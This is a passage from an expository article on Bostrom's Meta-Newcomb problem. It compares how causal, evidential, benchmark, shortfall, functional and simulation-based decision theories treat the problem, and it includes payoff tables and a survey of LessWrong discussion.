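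Armendt thinks that users of all three accounts can often skip the calculation and "just pick". This is good advice in Damascus, where a fair coin matches the equilibrium credences, but poor advice here. A chooser who knows she will toss a fair coin has a credence of 0.5 that she will two-box, and at that credence the expected payoff of one-boxing is $499,000 higher. If both forecasters foresee how the coin lands, she will get $500,500 on average, about half what she would get by taking only B. She can stay at the balance point only if her way of picking nearly always selects one-boxing.

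The obvious objection to permitting two-boxing is that everyone who does it gets $1,000, while one-boxers get a million. Causal theorists face the same objection in Newcomb's problem, where Spencer and Wells reply that two-boxers are poorer because they choose in rooms that contain only $1,000, while one-boxers choose in rooms that contain more than a million. On their view, the difference in winnings reflects the choosers' circumstances rather than the quality of their choices.

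That reply does not apply here. If the announcement is true, the Predictor is waiting to see what the two-boxer does, and she could have had $1,000,000 by taking only B. The one-boxer could have had $1,001,000. Their opportunities differ by $1,000, but their winnings differ by $999,000. In a case where the opportunities are equal, Spencer and Wells themselves infer that agents who end up poorer are irrational.

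An equilibrium theorist can still say that, given the two-boxer's evidence, two-boxing was as good a bet as one-boxing. She knew that she would get only $1,000 if she took both boxes, but a causal theorist treats that as news about her situation and holds that she should weigh her options by what she thinks they would cause. Armendt adds that every pure act in an unstable problem is open to foreseeable regret, so regret alone cannot show that an act was irrational. His point holds here, but it doesn't account for how unequal the regrets are.

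Deliberation might also affect what EDT recommends. According to the "tickle" defence of EDT, a sophisticated agent can learn enough about her own beliefs and desires to break the correlation between her act and the state of the world, so that EDT agrees with CDT. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that some processes of rational deliberation do this in Newcomb's problem. They could not do so here if the chooser is certain that the announcement is true. Whatever she learns about herself, two-boxing still implies that the predictor moves after her choice, and one-boxing that it has already moved, as long as she regards both acts as possible. EDT therefore keeps recommending one-boxing.

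### Comparing an act with its alternative

Several theories take the size of the regret into account. As *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* explains, Wedgwood's benchmark theory (2013) uses states outside your control, as CDT does, and probabilities conditional on the act, as EDT does. It uses those probabilities to weight how far the act's payoff in each state lies above or below the average payoff of your options in that state. Gallow has proposed a related theory, which Spencer sets out. For each act, you suppose that you perform it and ask how much more you could expect from the best alternative. You then choose the act with the smallest shortfall.

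With perfectly accurate forecasts, the two theories give these values:

| Problem | Act | Benchmark value | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb | Take only B | −$500 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb | Take both boxes | +$500 | $0 |
| Meta-Newcomb | Take only B | −$500 | $1,000 |
| Meta-Newcomb | Take both boxes | −$499,500 | $999,000 |

Both theories recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and one-boxing in Bostrom's. Each theory assigns one-boxing the same value in both problems. Two-boxing does much worse in Bostrom's because there it implies that Predictor is waiting and that the two-boxer is giving up a million dollars.

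EDT also recommends one-boxing, but for a different reason, and it disagrees with benchmark theory and Gallow's theory if box A holds more than half as much as the prize in B. If A holds $600,000, one-boxing is still better news, at $1,000,000 against $600,000, so EDT favours it. But the one-boxer now falls $600,000 short of what she could have had, and the two-boxer only $400,000 short, so benchmark theory and Gallow's theory both switch to two-boxing.

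Spencer rejects both theories because they recommend shell A in Three Shells whatever you expect to do. (The benchmark values are about 3.33 for A and 2.67 for each of the others.)

### What stability costs

Gallow calls a decision theory stable if it can rank your options using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act, without your credences about what you will do. EDT, benchmark theory and the shortfall theory are stable, but CDT is not.

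Gallow proves that no plausible stable theory satisfies a causal version of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. The principle implies that if your choice does not influence whether an event happens, and two acts are equally rational if it does not happen, you can compare the acts on the supposition that it does. For example, if someone offers you a bet that the world will end tonight, and no money will change hands if it does, you need only consider what happens if it doesn't.

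The proof also assumes that an option is irrational if its best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every other option, and that people who are neutral about risk treat an expected amount like a known one. Gallow uses the second assumption and the sure-thing principle to derive a rule about tables of causal values like the one for the Meta-Newcomb problem above. The rule is that adding a constant to every entry in a column, or multiplying the whole column by a positive number, must not change which act is rational.

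To apply the rule to that table, we subtract $1,000,000 from each entry in the first column and divide the result by 1,000. In the second column, we subtract $1,000 and divide by 999,000.

| | If you are sure you will take only B | If you are sure you will take both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only B | 0 | 1 |
| Take both boxes | 1 | 0 |

The two acts are now symmetrical, like the two cities in Death in Damascus. A stable theory that kept the sure-thing principle would therefore have to count one-boxing and two-boxing as equally rational and ignore the difference between losing $1,000 and losing $999,000.

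Gallow derives a contradiction by giving one of two symmetrical options a small advantage. With some low probability that doesn't depend on your choice, that option pays 1 and the other pays 0. The sure-thing principle implies that the favoured option is now more rational. But rescaling a column restores the symmetrical table, which implies that the two are equally rational. Gallow also shows that, under a slightly stronger assumption about dominated options, a weaker principle fails too. This principle applies only when both acts would have exactly the same outcome if the event did not occur.

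So anyone who one-boxes in Bostrom's case because a stable theory recommends it has to give up the principle. A small change to the story shows the drawback of doing so. Suppose the organisers may have cancelled the game before you arrived, in which case you get the same payment whatever you take. You are sure that they did not cancel if you take only B, but 99.95 percent confident that they did if you take both. Your choice does not affect whether they cancelled.

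Two-boxing now has an expected shortfall of only about $500, because what you take probably makes no difference. One-boxing still has a shortfall of $1,000. Benchmark theory and the shortfall theory therefore switch to two-boxing, even though they recommend one-boxing if the game is on and are indifferent if it is off. EDT also switches if the payment for a cancelled game is large enough, say $2,000,000. The possibility of cancellation never affects CDT's ranking in this way, but that ranking still depends on what you expect to do.

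## How LessWrong writers took up the problem

LessWrong is a discussion site about rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Bostrom's case has its own section in the site's *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), which Luke Muehlhauser wrote with a co-author under the username crazy88. They treat EDT and CDT as rivals that "win" or "lose" on each problem. CDT loses on Newcomb's problem because its followers leave with $1,000. Its defenders answer with cases like Nozick's two fathers, where EDT loses because its followers avoid a harmless act that would be bad news. Muehlhauser and crazy88 then offer the Meta-Newcomb problem as a possible reply from EDT's defenders.

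The LessWrong writers rename Predictor as Omega, a superintelligent machine, and Metapredictor as Meta-Omega. In their version, if Omega has already moved, it has left to play the next game with someone else. They also change Metapredictor's record from "excellent", Bostrom's word, to perfect. This helps because the puzzle depends on a nearly infallible Metapredictor, though even a perfect record leaves some room for doubt.

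Muehlhauser and crazy88 first present the case as a win for EDT, then largely take this back. They point out that CDT's recommendation depends on what the agent expects to do. If she has a "high credence" that she will two-box, then under CDT she ought to one-box, and vice versa. Bostrom doesn't give her credences, so they call the scenario "underspecified" and find it hard to draw conclusions from it. They move on to the psychopath button, because Egan does say that Paul thinks he is unlikely to press it.

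They are right that the credence is missing and that CDT's advice depends on it. But they don't give a number for "high", and their wording suggests that the two cases are evenly matched. With a perfect announcement, the balance point is a credence of 0.001 in two-boxing. Someone who is 99 percent sure that she will take only B would ordinarily be said to have a high credence, yet CDT still recommends that she take only B. CDT would first recommend one-boxing for almost any starting credence that Bostrom might have added.

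Adding one would not have settled the case, though, because the agent's credence changes as she deliberates. She also needs a rule for whether to act on her initial credence or the one she reaches by deliberating, and that rule has to come from a decision theory rather than from more detail in the story. The psychopath button case lacks the same rule. Muehlhauser and crazy88 more or less acknowledge this when they write that Egan had to make assumptions about how such an agent should decide, and that Arntzenius and Joyce have proposed alternatives.

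### Timeless and functional decision theory

Later in the FAQ, Muehlhauser and crazy88 introduce timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, but they don't apply it to Bostrom's case. In their summary, you should choose as if CDT were right and you were determining the result of an abstract computation that your decision is one instance of. If two perfect replicas of a person face the same choice in identical rooms, each should choose as if determining what both will do.

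The theory's successor is functional decision theory (FDT). In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) tell the agent to treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask which output would be best. They compare a chooser and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to the same sum. An FDT agent therefore doesn't consider the possibility of taking both boxes after a sufficiently competent predictor has foreseen her taking one.

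Both theories give the same result when applied to Bostrom's case. If Predictor is accurate, the payoffs are:

| What the decision procedure outputs | Predictor moves early | Predictor moves late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The columns are identical, so the agent needs no credence about when Predictor moves, and therefore none about her own choice. The causal theorist's regress depended on the belief that a box filled early would stay full if she took both, which this agent doesn't hold. If Predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the early column changes to $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and one-boxing still pays more in both columns.

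Randomising your choice doesn't make the timing matter again, at least under one natural rule. In a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson supposes that if you one-box with probability q, the predictor fills the box with probability q. Your expected payoff is then 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q) dollars. The average is the same if the predictor waits to see how your coin lands, and under either timing the best value of q is 1.

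FDT and EDT give the same answer here, but they differ in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. EDT advises against smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion, while FDT recommends smoking because the lesion does not contain a model of the agent's decision. This difference matters for Bostrom's case because he doesn't explain how Predictor makes his forecasts. If Predictor relied on a gene that was merely correlated with one-boxing, FDT would treat the contents of an early box as fixed, just as CDT does, and the regress could return.

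Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, criticizes FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that an agent should consider what would happen if she performed an act, not what would happen if FDT recommended it. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. She would get $1,001,000 by taking both, and Schwarz thinks it is irrelevant that the box would probably have been empty if FDT recommended two-boxing. He writes that what is in the box is "entirely outside her control." In Bostrom's case, this objection applies only if Predictor has already moved, and then $1,000 is at stake.

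*Defending Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post, replies to this sort of objection. The predictor runs a model of your decision procedure, and whatever you decide, the model produced the same decision before the predictor set the contents of the boxes. On this view, it is a mistake to reason as if the prediction were fixed. A causal theorist can accept that the model's output matches yours and still deny that you control it, so the reply is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares Schwarz's starting point.

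Schwarz also has a more technical complaint. An agent following FDT has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out probabilities under that supposition. This gap matters little in the Meta-Newcomb problem. It may be unclear whether supposing that your procedure outputs two-boxing makes an early move more or less likely, but the payoffs are the same either way.

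He also doubts that FDT agents do better, because that depends on how you measure success. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds this fault on both sides of the debate. He quotes Joyce declaring that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem and two of CDT's critics declaring that it is wrong, but neither side gives a formal argument.

### Whether you are the simulation

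Aaronson, a computer scientist, wanted to justify one-boxing without giving up ordinary causation. He argues that you could base your choice on anything, such as whether the words in some childhood memory have an odd number of letters, so anyone who can reliably predict the choice must be able to predict everything about you that might bear on it. He concludes that the predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it is another copy of you. If so, you can't tell whether you are the real chooser or the simulated one. If you are the simulated one, you choose before the predictor acts, and your choice causes him to fill the box or leave it empty.

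Aaronson returned to the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Neal arrived at it independently and published it in 2006 in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He also answers Nozick's example of the well-wisher, a friend who can see into the box. Neal replies that if you are in a simulation, your friend may not be there, and that if he is there and understands the situation, he will advise you to take only the opaque box.

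Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the calculation for the standard problem. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing if you are the simulation, and $1,000 less if you are real. With a credence of one half in each, the expected value of one-boxing is $499,500 higher. They also contrast this reasoning with theories like FDT, in which a single decision determines both the prediction and the physical choice. In their account, the simulated agent affects only the prediction and the real agent affects only the physical choice.

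LessWrong readers asked why the credence should be one half rather than 1 percent or 99 percent. For these payoffs it hardly matters. Let s be your credence that you are the simulation. The causal lead of one-boxing is

1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s) = 1,001,000s − 1,000 dollars,

which is positive when s is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. At 1 percent the lead is already $9,010.

The same doubt stops Bostrom's regress, because a chooser who expects to take only B can no longer be sure that her choice doesn't affect the money. An accurate simulation of her would hear Metapredictor's announcement too. It may be true that Predictor fills the box before the real chooser acts, and yet the simulated chooser acts before he fills it. If a chooser who expects to one-box gives this possibility a credence above about 0.1 percent, CDT tells her to go ahead. If she expects to two-box, CDT favours one-boxing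 anyway. (She might instead be Metapredictor's simulation, in which case her choice would affect only his announcement. What matters is that being Predictor's simulation is more than a thousandth as likely as being real.)

All this assumes that the simulated chooser cares what the real one wins. Aaronson stipulates this in a comment under his post, writing that your goal is to maximise the real you's earnings. Neal argues for it in his August 2026 paper. A simulated person would probably cease to exist soon after choosing, and if she didn't care about the real participant, she should decide as if she were real, which under CDT means two-boxing. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who has nearly the same thoughts as the real participant and can't be sure she isn't that person.

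Neal's paper discusses simulation in the most detail, and his support for one-boxing is limited. He thinks that predictors who rely on statistical patterns could be accurate enough to make EDT and CDT disagree, and that you should take both boxes when you face one. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating people's thoughts, in which case both theories recommend one-boxing. He doubts that anyone could simulate a human brain perfectly, since quantum mechanics rules out copying its exact state without disturbing it. He uses a credence of one half, and although the 0.1 percent threshold follows from his formula, he doesn't draw that conclusion himself. He also sets aside the case of someone who merely suspects a simulation, which could well be the position of Bostrom's chooser, because she knows Predictor's record but not his method.

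The threshold also rests on the assumption that a single simulation determines the prediction. Neal considers a predictor who runs three simulations and goes with the majority. If you are one of the three, your choice matters only when the other two disagree. So if you are confident that every version of you will one-box, you have a causal reason to two-box, and the decision is again self-undermining. Neal's solution is to randomise, taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns an average of eight cents more than always taking one box.

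Some LessWrong readers objected that a predictor doesn't need to copy you, since even a moderately good guesser makes one-boxers richer. Cooper and colleagues partly answer this by modeling a predictor who is right 75 percent of the time as one who tosses a coin, simulates you on tails and fills the box at random on heads. Your credence that you are the simulation should then be a quarter or a third, depending on how you count the simulated and real versions of yourself, and both are far above the threshold. They also suggest that you might identify with an accurate prediction even if nobody simulated you, which is harder to accept.

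One of Aaronson's anonymous readers offered a simpler explanation for a predictor who is never wrong, which is that he changes the contents of the boxes after you choose. The reader thought this more likely than a perfect simulation, and so one-boxed. The reader had inferred Bostrom's late move from the predictor's record, without being told of it in the rules.

### Uncertainty about the theory

LessWrong writers also use "meta" for decisions made under uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. In the Meta-Newcomb problem, "meta" refers instead to the second predictor, and the causal theorist has no doubts about CDT. One proposal for handling uncertainty between theories is to weight the value each theory assigns to an option by your credence in that theory. Its proponent imagines a transparent box with a wish that will save a million children, and an opaque box that holds an identical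 wish and a stick of gum if the predictor expects you to leave the transparent one. EDT favours one-boxing by only a stick of gum, while CDT favours two-boxing by a million lives, so even a modest credence in CDT should lead you to two-box. A critic replied that slight doubt about the predictor's accuracy would favour two-boxing here anyway.

The same weighting would make one-boxing a stable choice in Bostrom's case. Suppose a chooser is certain that she will take only B and that the announcement is true. Two-boxing is $1,000 ahead by CDT's calculation, and one-boxing is $999,000 ahead by EDT's. If her credence in EDT is above 0.1 percent and the rest is in CDT, the weighted total is higher for one-boxing, and she has no reason to change her mind.
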